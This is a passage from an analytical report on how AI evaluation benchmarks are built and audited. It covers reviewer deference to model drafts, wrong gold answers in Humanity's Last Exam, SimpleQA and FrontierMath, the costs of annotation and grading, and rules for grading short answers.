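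These were judgements about themes, on which even unaided people often disagreed. Crowd workers also have less reason than experts to reject a suggestion. Some of the increase may be real improvement, if GPT-4 noticed themes that people had missed. A factual answer with a source gives reviewers something firmer to check. The figures therefore show that the danger exists, but they shouldn't be applied to short factual answers.

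Schroeder and colleagues also point out that people who see the same suggestions agree more often, whether or not the suggestions are right. All five workers endorsed 38% of GPT-4's labels when the suggestions were already highlighted, up from 8% when they were not. High agreement between reviewers of a shared draft is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than agreement between people who worked alone. The ProMQA annotators' judgements agreed at a rate of 0.87. If that is raw agreement and each annotator approved about 80% of the drafts, Scott's π, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.59, and it does not correct for the effect of the shared draft.

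Medical studies come closer to checking factual answers, because researchers can plant errors and count how many the reviewers miss. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-written replies to patients, 4 of which contained errors. The physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service.

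In a randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Those whose recommendations contained planted errors in three cases scored 73.3%, while those who got unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

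*Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes the study with the largest drop in accuracy, a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues. When radiologists saw a wrong rating that they believed came from an AI, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had first shown ten correct ratings to build trust, which probably made the effect larger. But a reviewer of model-written answers may well have a similar experience if the first dozen drafts are all good.

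Not every study finds that reviewers defer to the model. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students accepted about 70% of a model's suggested labels, and this share did not rise over time. They corrected many labels, and students who had suggestions were more accurate overall. But the suggestions came without the fluent explanations that today's models can supply.

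Expertise helps when reviewers can compare an explanation with what they already know. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a 2026 study in which nearly 800 people judged skin conditions with an AI's help. Wrong advice with an explanation lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. But physicians, too, deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own opinion. People also defer more when an output is harder to check, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This is a problem for difficult benchmarks, whose answers are hard to check by design.

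The order of work is therefore the easiest thing to change. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what texts reveal about their speakers, annotators saw the model's output only after making their own judgements. The model still helped by catching clues that people had missed in earlier rounds of labelling. One was the Italian sentence "Questo non sembra vegetariano!" ("This doesn't look vegetarian!"), a sign that the speaker was vegetarian. With this order, the model saves much less time on answers, because people have to work them out anyway, but it can still draft the questions.

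A team that can't afford blind answers for every question can still measure what its reviewers miss by planting wrong answers among the drafts. The planted errors need to resemble the model's real mistakes, since reviewers will catch absurd ones and look more careful than they are. Suppose that 50 of 500 drafts are wrong and a reviewer approves 40% of the wrong ones and all the correct ones. The finished set will have 470 questions, 20 of them with wrong gold answers, an error rate of about 4%. A second reviewer would remove some of those 20, but probably fewer than if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, because an answer plausible enough to get past one person is more likely to get past another.

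## Errors in published gold answers

Human-reviewed benchmarks can still contain many wrong gold answers. Audits of well-known sets have found error rates far above the 3% that OpenAI estimated for SimpleQA. How much these errors distort a model's score depends on how good the model is.

### What a wrong gold answer does to a score

Let ρ be the share of questions whose gold answer is wrong, p the model's accuracy on the other questions, and m the probability that the model's response happens to match a wrong gold answer. The measured score is then

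S = (1 − ρ)p + ρm.

With ρ = 0.10, p = 0.90 and m = 0.05, this gives a score of 0.81 + 0.005, or 81.5%. If the model would also have answered 90% of the faulty questions correctly, the errors lower its score by 8.5 points. In general the loss is ρ(p − m), so it grows as the model improves.

| True accuracy | Measured score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.5% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 45.5% | 4.5 |
| 90% | 81.5% | 8.5 |
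| 95% | 86.0% | 9.0 |
| 100% | 90.5% | 9.5 |

Wrong gold answers lower a weak model's score only a little, because it would have failed most of the faulty questions anyway. For a strong model, they can account for most of its apparent mistakes. When a model's true accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, its real mistakes halve, but its measured failure rate falls only from 18.5% to 14%, so real progress looks like a slowdown.

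Rankings are more robust. If two models have the same m, the errors shrink the gap between them by a tenth but don't change their order. To erase a true lead of two points, the weaker model would have to match wrong gold answers at least 18 percentage points more often than the stronger one, which is unlikely unless its training data included those answers.

### How the exam's makers checked it

The best-documented case is Humanity's Last Exam, whose 2,500 questions came from nearly 1,000 contributors. About a quarter are multiple choice and the rest have short answers. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that contributors first had to show that leading models failed each question. All of the models had to fail a short-answer question, and all but one had to fail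 a multiple-choice question. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers with graduate degrees.

In the first round, one to three reviewers helped the writer improve each question. In the second, the organisers and reviewers picked the best questions. Reviewers could skip checking an answer if it would take a long time, so the accuracy of the answers depended largely on the writers.

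The requirement that models fail made this worse because, as with SimpleQA, it let through nearly every question with a wrong gold answer. If only 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong gold answer, those 2,100 questions would make up 16% of the 13,000 that reached the reviewers. This is only an illustration, since many attempts were probably new versions of the same question.

Before release, the organisers had students from leading US universities fully solve two samples of 200 questions. Whenever a student flagged an error, the students, organisers and question writers discussed it until they agreed. The first sample revealed common faults, such as answers that depended on rounded numbers, and the organisers removed or revised similar questions. After the second sample, they estimated an "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4%. With 200 questions, sampling error alone could move that figure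 by about five percentage points either way.

The organisers also invited the public to report errors in *Humanity's Last Exam*. According to Scale AI's page on the exam, this programme ended on March 21, 2025. The organisers removed the correctly reported errors, along with questions that a web search could easily answer, and fixed the set at 2,500 questions on April 3. Models scored about the same on the final set as before.

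### FutureHouse's audit and the reply

In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published its own check of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI analysis, and concluded that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers, with a margin of error of 3.7 points.

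One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter, and the gold answer is oganesson. FutureHouse objected that people have only ever made a few atoms of it, that theory predicts it would be a solid, and that papers on the Earth's noble gases don't include it. FutureHouse blamed the rule that models had to fail each question, which rewarded trick questions that also confused their writers and reviewers.

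The organisers then reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. They argue against relying on one reviewer, because another reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer.

That is a fair point, since failing to find evidence for an answer doesn't make it wrong. But letting the writer reply creates a bias in the other direction. Writers had earned co-authorship, and sometimes prize money, with these questions, and they know more about their narrow topic than the person who doubts them.

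The organisers also say that some questions draw on contributors' own laboratory work, which outsiders can't easily verify from the literature. Such an answer may well be true, but if only its author can check it, it isn't human-verified in any useful sense, and a model that answers differently can't be shown to be wrong.

Their last argument is that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, so outside reviewers were wrong to look for a source that proved it. One question that FutureHouse criticised asks what adult snakeflies have been recorded feeding on. The gold answer is nectar, for which FutureHouse found no good source. Most of the other options are plants or insects from New Zealand, which has no snakeflies, so a test-taker can reach "nectar" largely by elimination. This defence doesn't work for an open question made by removing the options, because the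 gold answer then has to be true and not just better than the alternatives.

If m is 0.05, a perfect model would score only about 83% on these subjects even at the lower estimate of 18% wrong gold answers, and about 72% if FutureHouse's 29% is right.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* also announced HLE-Rolling, a separate version that the organisers would update regularly with corrections and new questions. They expect researchers to move to it once models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original. Organisers can fix errors in a rolling version as people find them, but scores are comparable only if they come from the same edition.

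### Rechecking all 2,500 questions

In February 2026, researchers at Alibaba published *HLE-Verified*, a revision of the whole of Humanity's Last Exam. They divided every item into the question, the gold answer and the writer's explanation, and used the explanation mainly to find contradictions.

In the first stage, the researchers looked for items that could stay as they were. Outside experts judged each part of an item, and several models attempted each question eight times so the researchers could see how often they reproduced the gold answer. Alibaba's own experts then weighed both kinds of evidence. They passed an item only if they had positive reasons to think its question and answer were sound, not merely because they had found no fault.

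In the second stage, two teams of experts separately proposed repairs to items that seemed fixable, correcting the question first, then the solution and then the answer. They weren't allowed to change what an item tested. Further repairs were generated by models, and Alibaba's experts chose among the proposals or combined them.

| Outcome | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed without changes | 668 | 27% |
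| Revised and confirmed | 1,143 | 46% |
| Left uncertain | 689 | 28% |

This doesn't mean that 73% of the gold answers were wrong. Some of the revised items had a fault only in the explanation, which plays no part in scoring. The uncertain group also depends on what the experts could judge. The second stage covered mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and the researchers put items from fields that are harder to settle in the uncertain group.

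The researchers then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the changes. The "altered" columns cover only items with an edited question or gold answer.

| Model | All, before | All, after | Altered, before | Altered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
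| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Most models gained 7 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 points on the altered items. Their ranking stayed the same, although the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro narrowed from 7.1 points to 4.9.

These gains also give a rough estimate of how many items had a fault that could affect scores. For most models, the gain on the full set was about 26% of the gain on the altered items. If scores on the other items didn't change, the altered items make up about a quarter of the set. The share of wrong gold answers is probably lower, because some of the edits only repaired notation, but a quarter still falls within the 15% to 29% range from the earlier audits.

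### Can a model developer audit a benchmark?

Alibaba develops the Qwen models and included them in the comparison, so it had a reason to prefer corrections that raised their scores. The results don't suggest that it favored the Qwen models. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, less than GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 or Grok 4.1, and didn't overtake any of its rivals.

The objection that models were used in the repairs is harder to dismiss. Any edit that moves a gold answer closer to the output models tend to produce will raise their scores, whether or not the new answer is right. The gains of 30 to 40 points therefore can't prove that the corrections are right, although the Alibaba researchers treat them as a sign of how much the old errors had lowered models' scores.

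The table also suggests that the models did better on the altered items, once repaired, than on the untouched ones. If the altered items are about 26% of the set, GPT-5.2 must have scored about 40% on the untouched items, compared with 52% on the altered ones after repair. For Grok 4.1 the figures are 24% and 43%. One possible explanation is that many of the faulty questions were easy and had survived the original filter only because their gold answers were wrong. The untouched items also include uncertain ones that may still be faulty. But one would also expect this pattern if the models' suggestions had influenced the experts, and it is impossible to tell from the scores which explanation is right.

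The procedure had some protection against this, since experts made the final decisions and, under the researchers' rules, agreement among models didn't prove an answer correct. But reviewers who see a plausible answer tend to accept it. A better test would be to have outside experts answer a random sample of the revised questions without seeing the old or new answers.

Readers can also check individual corrections, and some are clearly right. In one medical item, the original answer for the site of damage causing a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye, was the reticular formation. The corrected answer is the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus. In a geometry item, the original formula failed on small cases the researchers worked out, and the new one, n(n + 1)/2, follows from a standard theorem.

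Another correction is debatable. The question is about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft text that the first accepts or rejects piece by piece. It asks what share of the draft should be accepted if the same model plays both roles. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because graphics chips round numbers differently in the two roles. The researchers changed it to exactly 1, since the acceptance probability is min(1, P_target / P_draft) and the two probabilities are equal. That is right in theory, but the question's writer seems to have had real hardware in mind, where the original answer is defensible. It might have been better to reword the question to specify which case was meant.

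The reported results may also contain a copying error, since Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking have identical scores before the revision on both the full set (30.00%) and the altered items (14.20%). The corrected scores are best treated as provisional. The conclusion that the original exam contained many errors is much safer, because FutureHouse and the exam's own organisers had reached it separately.

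### Why SimpleQA shrank to 1,000 questions

Google's cleaned version of SimpleQA keeps 1,000 of the original 4,326 questions. Most of the others were removed for reasons unrelated to wrong answers. Haas and colleagues report how many questions were left after each step, which gives the following breakdown.

| Reason for removal | Questions |
|---|---|
| Shared a source page with another question | 1,231 |
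| Too similar to another question | 431 |
| Source's publisher restricts use of its pages by AI companies | 809 |
| Better balance of topics and answer types | 637 |
| Ambiguous, or sources conflicted | 145 |
| Too easy for current models | 73 |

For example, the original set contained 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Removing most of them makes the set more varied but doesn't show whether their answers were right.

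Haas and colleagues looked for problems with the answers only after making the other cuts, when 1,218 questions were left. They removed 145 of these (12%), of which 101 were the ambiguous or conflicting questions mentioned earlier and 44 were numerical questions for which the sources gave values more than 5% away from the gold answer. The 145 are only 4% of all 3,326 removals, but the 12% is more relevant because it counts only the questions that reached this check. It doesn't include answers they corrected without removing the question.

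That is four times OpenAI's estimate, but the two rates don't measure quite the same thing. OpenAI counted the faults found when a third person answered a random sample. Haas and colleagues used models with web search to look for conflicting sources, and their 1,218 questions weren't a random sample. When choosing among similar questions, they preferred ones that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. As with Humanity's Last Exam, this favours questions with wrong gold answers. The true rate for the original set could therefore be well below 12% and still above 3%.

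The cleaning had a modest effect on scores. Haas and colleagues tracked Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1, here the harmonic mean of its accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on those it attempted. Removing the conflicting questions raised the score from 54.0 to 56.5, and adding acceptable ranges to numerical answers raised it to 58.4. The researchers then dropped the 73 easy questions to leave more room for progress, which lowered it to 55.6. That is close to the model's 55.1 on the original SimpleQA, so comparing only those two scores hides most of the effect of correcting the errors.

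### FrontierMath's corrections

The largest gap between an early estimate and a later audit is in FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Mathematicians reviewed each problem before its release, and others gave a random subsample a second review. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported that about one problem in 20 needed correcting.

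On June 12, 2026, Epoch released a second version that fixed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives these figures:

| | Before | Corrected | Removed | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls these "small but critical errors". A small error can be critical because a script compares only the model's final answer with the gold answer, so every model that solves the problem is marked wrong if the gold answer has one wrong digit.

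The benchmark has grown since 2024, so the two error rates don't describe the same set of problems. The first estimate also missed many errors because the problems are hard to check. A typical one takes a specialist hours or days, and a reviewer who follows the writer's solution can easily repeat a mistake in it. Models couldn't help at the time because none could solve more than 2% of the problems, so a model's disagreement with a gold answer was almost no evidence of an error.

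The correction makes older scores hard to interpret. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro got 50% on Tiers 1–3 of the uncorrected version. If all 128 faulty problems in those tiers had caused correct responses to be marked wrong, a perfect model could have scored only 57%, and GPT-5.4 Pro would have been close to the maximum. Some of the errors may not have affected the scoring, so the real maximum was probably higher. When the corrected version came out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87%. The difference between 50% and 87% reflects both a better model and better gold answers, so the two scores shouldn't appear on the same chart.

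Epoch AI found that models ranked similarly on both versions and that scores rose for all models. The formula predicts this when m is low for every model. The rise in scores is also mildly reassuring about contamination. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to most of its problems, and a model that had memorised wrong gold answers would have lost points when Epoch corrected them.

### When strong models disagree with the gold answer

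As models improve, a larger share of their disagreements with the gold answers involve gold answers that are wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions have wrong gold answers, and let m be 0.05 again. Any model will then contradict about 95 of the 100 wrong gold answers. A model with 30% accuracy will also miss 630 of the 900 questions with correct gold answers, so only 13% of its disagreements point to a wrong gold answer. A model with 90% accuracy will miss only 90 of those 900, which raises the share to 51%.

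Several models giving the same alternative answer is stronger evidence that the gold answer is wrong. Suppose that three strong models do this on 70 of the 100 faulty questions and on 18 of the 900 sound ones. The gold answer is then wrong in about 80% of these cases. But automatically replacing it with the models' answer would introduce 18 new errors, which would be hard to find later because the models' answers would match them.

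Models learn from much of the same text, so they can share a misconception. This is a particular risk in a benchmark like Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers selected questions that several models got wrong. Some of those questions may be there because a common belief is mistaken, and a good question of that kind should lead models to agree confidently on the wrong answer.

A model's stated confidence gives some evidence of whether a question or its gold answer is faulty. When the Alibaba researchers repaired faulty question wordings, models' average stated confidence rose by about 2 to 11 points, which suggests that it had partly reflected the ambiguity. On the altered items, GPT-5.2's calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 63 to 28. Before the revision, it had often been confident in answers that were marked wrong. But GPT-4o had a calibration error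 of 89% on the original exam and got only 2.7% of the questions right. A model this overconfident will also confidently contradict correct gold answers.

A model's agreement with the gold answer doesn't prove the answer right either. One question in the exam asks how long a single-dose ampoule may be used after being punctured in a sterile environment, and the gold answer is one hour. FutureHouse concluded from the US pharmacy standard that this limit applies to vials, and that an ampoule must be used at once. It also found that AI research tools tend to repeat the one-hour answer, apparently because of a misleading slide on a pharmacy board's website. The question's author may have made the same mistake. Reviewing only the questions where a model disagrees with the gold answer would miss this error whenever the model repeats it.

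An audit should therefore include a random sample of questions on which models agree with the gold answer, as well as questions on which they differ. Otherwise it will correct the errors that lower models' scores but miss those that raise them. The experts should answer both groups of questions without knowing which group a question belongs to or what the models answered. If they confirm that a gold answer is wrong, the benchmark's makers can correct it, publish the change under a new version number and rerun the older models, so that score gains from the corrections aren't mistaken for improvements in the models.

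## What the human work and the grading cost

Rechecking gold answers takes expert time, which is usually the largest expense in an open-ended evaluation. A budget is easier to judge if it lists the costs of gold answers, human grading and computing separately. A team pays once to make and verify the gold answers, plus any later repairs, but pays for human grading again with every model it tests. Computing costs are the fees for running the tested models and any model that drafts questions or grades answers. Published figures often cover only one of these three costs, so the cost per question in the projects below ranges from less than one cent to $200.

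### What gold answers have cost

*Humanity's Last Exam* had a prize pool of $500,000, which paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The pool averaged $200 for each of the 2,500 questions in the final set, but at least 1,950 of them won nothing. Their writers worked for the chance of a prize and for co-authorship. The reviewers' pay was an additional cost, because the pool went only to writers. If each of the 13,000 questions that reached human review got one to three reviews of three to five minutes each, the reviews would have taken 650 to 3,250 hours and cost $32,500 to $162,500 at $50 an hour.

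For *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials*, Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues (2019) hired 16 doctors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, to write, answer and verify questions about clinical trials. Each question asked whether a trial had found that one treatment significantly raised or lowered an outcome compared with another, or made no significant difference. Writing a question with its answer and a supporting passage cost $0.99 on average. A second doctor's answer cost $0.58, and verification by a third cost $0.27.

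The total of $1.84 per question comes to roughly $18,700 for all 10,137 questions. The cost was low partly because the doctors earned only $14 to $19 an hour, and partly because the work was quick. At those rates, writing took about three minutes, answering two and a half minutes and verifying one minute. The doctors had the article in front of them and only three possible answers to choose from. Deriving an answer or searching for it takes much longer.

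Pay was no higher in some recent projects. *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark of legal advice in Chinese, paid undergraduates $7 an hour and two experts with master's degrees in law $15. The undergraduates earned $560 for drafting 800 requests for advice, or $0.70 per request. The experts each spent 15 hours on the review of all 800, which added $0.56 per request. *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for searching expert material that includes images, also paid a base rate of $7 an hour. Each question took 10 minutes to annotate and 4 to validate, so it cost about $1.63 at that rate.

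Academics' time costs more, even when it isn't billed. *Who Annotates in NLP?* values the work of its 12 annotators, from master's students to professors, at about €6,300, based on standard German research pay. Their hours appear to total 160, which works out to about €39 an hour. These rates vary with the country and the kind of person hired, so a team that needs practising American lawyers or physicians should get quotes before relying on any of them.

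Volunteers can make a dataset look cheaper still. Wang and colleagues' dataset of values in news stories took 455 person-hours of checking and cost about $5,600. Roughly $2,500 of that went to paid checkers and the rest to model fees. Some of the checkers were volunteers, so the average pay was only about $5.50 an hour. At $50 an hour, the same checking would have cost $22,750. People settled only 9% of the 168,061 labels, and checking all of them at the same pace would have taken about 5,000 hours.

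### When a model writes the questions

Having a model write the questions saves most of the writing work, but people still have to check them. *RealMedQA* (Kell, Roberts et al., 2024) compared questions written by six UK medical students and junior doctors with questions written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, a now very old OpenAI model. Each question was paired with a recommendation from Britain's national treatment guidelines that was supposed to answer it. Four of the students then checked 800 pairs with human-written questions and 400 with the model's, without knowing which were which. They counted a pair as usable if a doctor might plausibly ask the question and the recommendation fully answered it.

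| | Students | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, per pair | $2.55 | far below one cent |
| Checking, per pair | $1.21 | $1.21 |
| Usable share | 22% | 13% |
| Cost per usable pair | $17 | $9 |

With writing cost w, checking cost c and usable share y, each usable pair costs

(w + c) / y.

For the students this is $3.76 / 0.222, or about $17. The model's pairs were cheaper because checking was cheap, even though the checkers had to read nearly eight of its drafts for each usable one, compared with four or five of the students'. If each check had cost more than about $3.60 and nothing else had changed, the students' questions would have been cheaper. A current model would probably write more usable questions, which would favor the model.

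The usable shares are uncertain because the checkers often disagreed about whether a recommendation fully answered a question. Their agreement on this, measured by Cohen's κ, was only 0.37 for the students' pairs and 0.22 for the model's. The model's roughly 100,000 pairs cost $14 to write, but checking them all would have cost about $121,000.

The more recent *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) also leaves its human spot checks out of its reported cost. It used GPT-5 to write ambiguous questions about company filings and further model calls to test them. Model fees were $0.31 per accepted question, or about $309 for 1,000. Only 11.3% of the candidate passages led to an accepted question, and about half of the fees went on the passages that failed. The spot checks covered 10–20% of the accepted questions. If each check took 20 minutes at $50 an hour, checking 100 to 200 of 1,000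 questions would add about $1,700 to $3,300, or five to eleven times the model fees.

Model fees can be substantial next to wages, though. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that crowd workers cost about £0.41 for each text labelled by three people. It estimates $0.36 per text for GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive OpenAI model, and at most $0.0025 for a model run on a team's own hardware. Labelling opinions in a text is much quicker than verifying a difficult answer, so models would be far cheaper relative to expert wages.

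### A worked budget

For example, if a team wants 1,000 questions with short answers and three people each spend 20 minutes on every question, the work takes 1,000 hours. At $50 an hour, the gold answers cost $50,000.

People then grade the responses by hand at one minute each, about the time Chandak and colleagues needed for MMLU-Pro. Grading one model's 1,000 responses takes nearly 17 hours and costs about $833. After 60 models, the team has spent as much on grading as on the gold answers.

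If k people each spend t minutes on a question, and grading a response takes g minutes, the two costs are equal after

N = kt / g

models. The number of questions drops out because it multiplies both costs, and so does the hourly rate if graders earn the same as the people who make the answers. With three people, 20 minutes and one minute, N is 60.

| Assumption | Gold answers | Grading per model | Models until the costs are equal |
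|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes per person, 1 minute to grade | $50,000 | $833 | 60 |
| Same, with two graders per response | $50,000 | $1,667 | 30 |
| 1 hour per person, 1 minute to grade | $150,000 | $833 | 180 |
| 1 hour per person, 5 minutes to grade | $150,000 | $4,167 | 36 |

If each of the three experts needs an hour per question, the gold answers cost $150,000, and the total cost of grading exceeds that only after 180 models. An hour each is reasonable for hard material. For Classroom Final Exam, experts spent 945 hours screening and revising existing problems, rather than writing new ones, to produce 449 questions, or about 2.1 hours per question.

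Harder questions usually also take longer to grade. Chandak and colleagues spent about five minutes on each GPQA-Diamond question and graded four responses in that time, or 1.25 minutes per response. At that speed, the costs would be equal after 144 models. A grader who returns later to grade one new model has to understand each question again, so each response would take between 1.25 and 5 minutes.

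Every repeated run counts as another model if people grade it, so a developer that tests a new version every week would reach sixty models in about 14 months. A research group that compares ten models once would spend $8,333 on grading, a sixth of the cost of its gold answers, and might reasonably keep grading by hand.

A model grader removes nearly all of this cost. For FinInteract, Wang and colleagues list GPT-5's prices as $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. If it reads 500 tokens and writes 200 for each response, grading 1,000 responses costs about $2.60 instead of $833. Having a person check 100 of its decisions at a minute each would add $83, so human work would still account for most of the grading budget.

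Reusing existing questions saves even more money. When Chandak and colleagues converted multiple-choice questions, two people each spent about a minute per item on 800 items from MMLU-Pro and kept 493. At $50 an hour, that would be $2.70 per usable question, including the time spent grading a response. The same calculation gives about $13 for GPQA-Diamond. The questions they kept work without options, but the annotators weren't verifying the gold answers from scratch, so any errors in the original answers could remain.

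### Open questions cost no more to run

Answer matching adds a running cost because a second model has to read every response. Chandak and colleagues compared the total cost of testing 17 models on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro with open questions and with multiple choice, including the grader's fees. Open questions cost no more than multiple choice when DeepSeek-V3 was the grader, and could be cheaper with Llama-4-Scout, a smaller model that agreed best with their human graders.

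The saving came from shorter responses, since all the models wrote more when they could see the options. They usually tried to solve the problem first, and if their result wasn't on the list, they tried again or went through the options one by one. Model companies charge for the text a model writes, and solving a problem takes much more text than comparing two answers.

Open questions are cheaper to run whenever

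G < M − F,

where G is the cost of grading one response, M is the cost of generating a response with options and F is the cost of generating one without them. Suppose that a model charges $10 per million tokens and writes 1,200 tokens with options and 900 without. Leaving out the options saves $0.003 per question. A grader that costs $0.001 per response uses up a third of the saving, while one that costs $0.005 makes the open format dearer.

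The result therefore depends on an inexpensive grader with little to read. Chandak and colleagues had models that reason at length put their final answer between tags, and graded only that part. A grader that has to read pages of working, or that reasons at length itself, could cost more than the shorter responses save. The result also depends on models writing out their reasoning in both formats. If they reply with a single letter instead, multiple choice costs less than any open-ended test because there is almost no output to pay for, but the team learns little about models that need to reason before they answer.

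In either format, computing is usually cheaper than human grading for questions like these. Chandak and colleagues limited responses to 16,384 tokens. If a model used the whole limit on all 1,000 questions at $10 per million tokens, its responses would cost about $164, a fifth of the cost of human grading.

### Why the costs rise

Difficult questions take longer to answer, and some of that time produces no usable independent answer. The people who tried to solve LiveBrowseComp's 335 questions failed on 69% of them. If they spent the required two hours on each failed question before giving up, those attempts took more than 460 hours, which would cost about $23,000 at $50 an hour.

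Harder questions also lead to more discarded drafts. *Humanity's Last Exam* received 28 submissions for every question it kept, because most were too easy for the models of the time. At 20 minutes per submission, that would be more than nine hours of writing per question kept. The true figure is probably lower, since many submissions were new versions of earlier ones. But stronger models answer more drafts correctly, so a team that keeps only the questions models fail will need more drafts each year for every question it keeps.

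Specialists charge more per hour, and a project usually needs them for the questions that take the longest. If the hourly rate in the worked budget rises from $50 to $150, the gold answers cost $150,000. If each person also needs an hour instead of 20 minutes, the answers cost $450,000. Scarcity can also cause delays. MRMR's annotation and validation took three months, partly because its organisers advised people to do no more than ten questions a day. FinInteract was short of suitable material instead, because some kinds of ambiguity hardly ever occur in company filings.

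Answers that go out of date add a cost every year. If 5% of the 1,000 gold answers change annually, replacing those 50 answers at the original $50 each costs $2,500. Finding them costs about $4,200 if one person spends five minutes checking each of the 1,000 answers. It would be cheaper to record when each answer might change, such as the date of the next election, and recheck only the answers that are due. SimpleQA's rule against changeable answers avoids the expense.

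Leaks can be much more expensive because they may spoil many questions at once. If a model's training data included the questions and gold answers, a high score may come from memory. In *MMBench-Live*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cite Meta's Llama 2 report, which found that more than 16% of MMLU's questions were contaminated in this way. Replacing 16% of the questions in the worked budget would cost $8,000, and replacing all of them would cost $50,000.

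A team can prepare for this by making extra questions at the start and keeping them private. In the worked budget, 200 spare questions would cost $10,000. *Humanity's Last Exam* kept a private set to measure whether models had overfitted to the public questions. It also used a backup pool to replace some of the questions that models could answer by searching the web.

Automatic replacement is far cheaper. Liu and colleagues' system collects recent images and writes new multiple-choice questions about them, imitating an older benchmark, MMBench. It produced 5,900 questions in one to two hours for about $30. They estimate that building a set that size by hand would cost thousands to tens of thousands of dollars. When people checked samples, 96% of the answers were correct, which suggests that the full set has about 230 wrong ones. Finding them would cost about $24,600 if one person spent five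 minutes on each of the 5,900 answers at $50 an hour.

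## Grading short answers

Even a gold answer that three people spent an hour making can leave open whether "8,333" is close enough to "8,282". The team has to set the tolerance before grading anything, because afterwards it can see which models each choice would help. If one model tends to round its numbers and another gives every digit, someone who sets the tolerance after reading their answers is partly deciding which model scores higher.

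### Rules to settle first

To find the cases that needed rules, Haas and colleagues collected responses from several models, ran OpenAI's original model grader for SimpleQA ten times on each one with its randomness turned up, and read the responses whose ten grades disagreed most. The grader was inconsistent on approximate numbers, evasive replies, claims that the information doesn't exist, and correct answers with extra details. Adding rules for these cases lengthened the grader's instructions from 963 words to 1,124.

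The revised instructions allow three grades. The table paraphrases some of their examples for the question about the names of Barack Obama's children.

| Response | Grade |
|---|---|
| Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure | Correct |
| It may be James, but you should check | Incorrect |
| Malia | Incorrect |
| One is Malia, but I'm not sure about the other | Not attempted |
| I don't know the names, but he has three children | Incorrect |
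| I can't answer without the web, but he has two children | Not attempted |

If a model commits to an answer, the grade depends on whether that answer is right, even if the model expresses doubt. A partial answer counts as an error if the model presents it as complete, but not if the model admits that the rest is missing. A refusal doesn't count as an error unless the model adds a false fact.

If a response lists several guesses but eventually settles on one, only that one is graded. If it settles on none, it counts as not attempted and earns no credit. Chandak and colleagues gave their matcher looser instructions. They allowed a response to include "additional possible correct answers" as long as it covers the gold answer, and they told the matcher not to assess correctness. A matcher that follows these instructions literally might accept "Athens, Tokyo or London" when the gold answer is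 "Athens", so a team that borrows them should add a rule that a response must settle on one answer.

Graders also need a rule for extra detail. When asked who governed Assam from February 16 to May 27, 1949, a model correctly answered Sri Prakasa but gave May 1950 as the end of his term. Under Haas and colleagues' instructions, the grader grades the name and ignores everything else unless it contradicts the gold answer. A stricter rule could require the whole response to be true, but the grader would then have to check facts that aren't in the gold answer.

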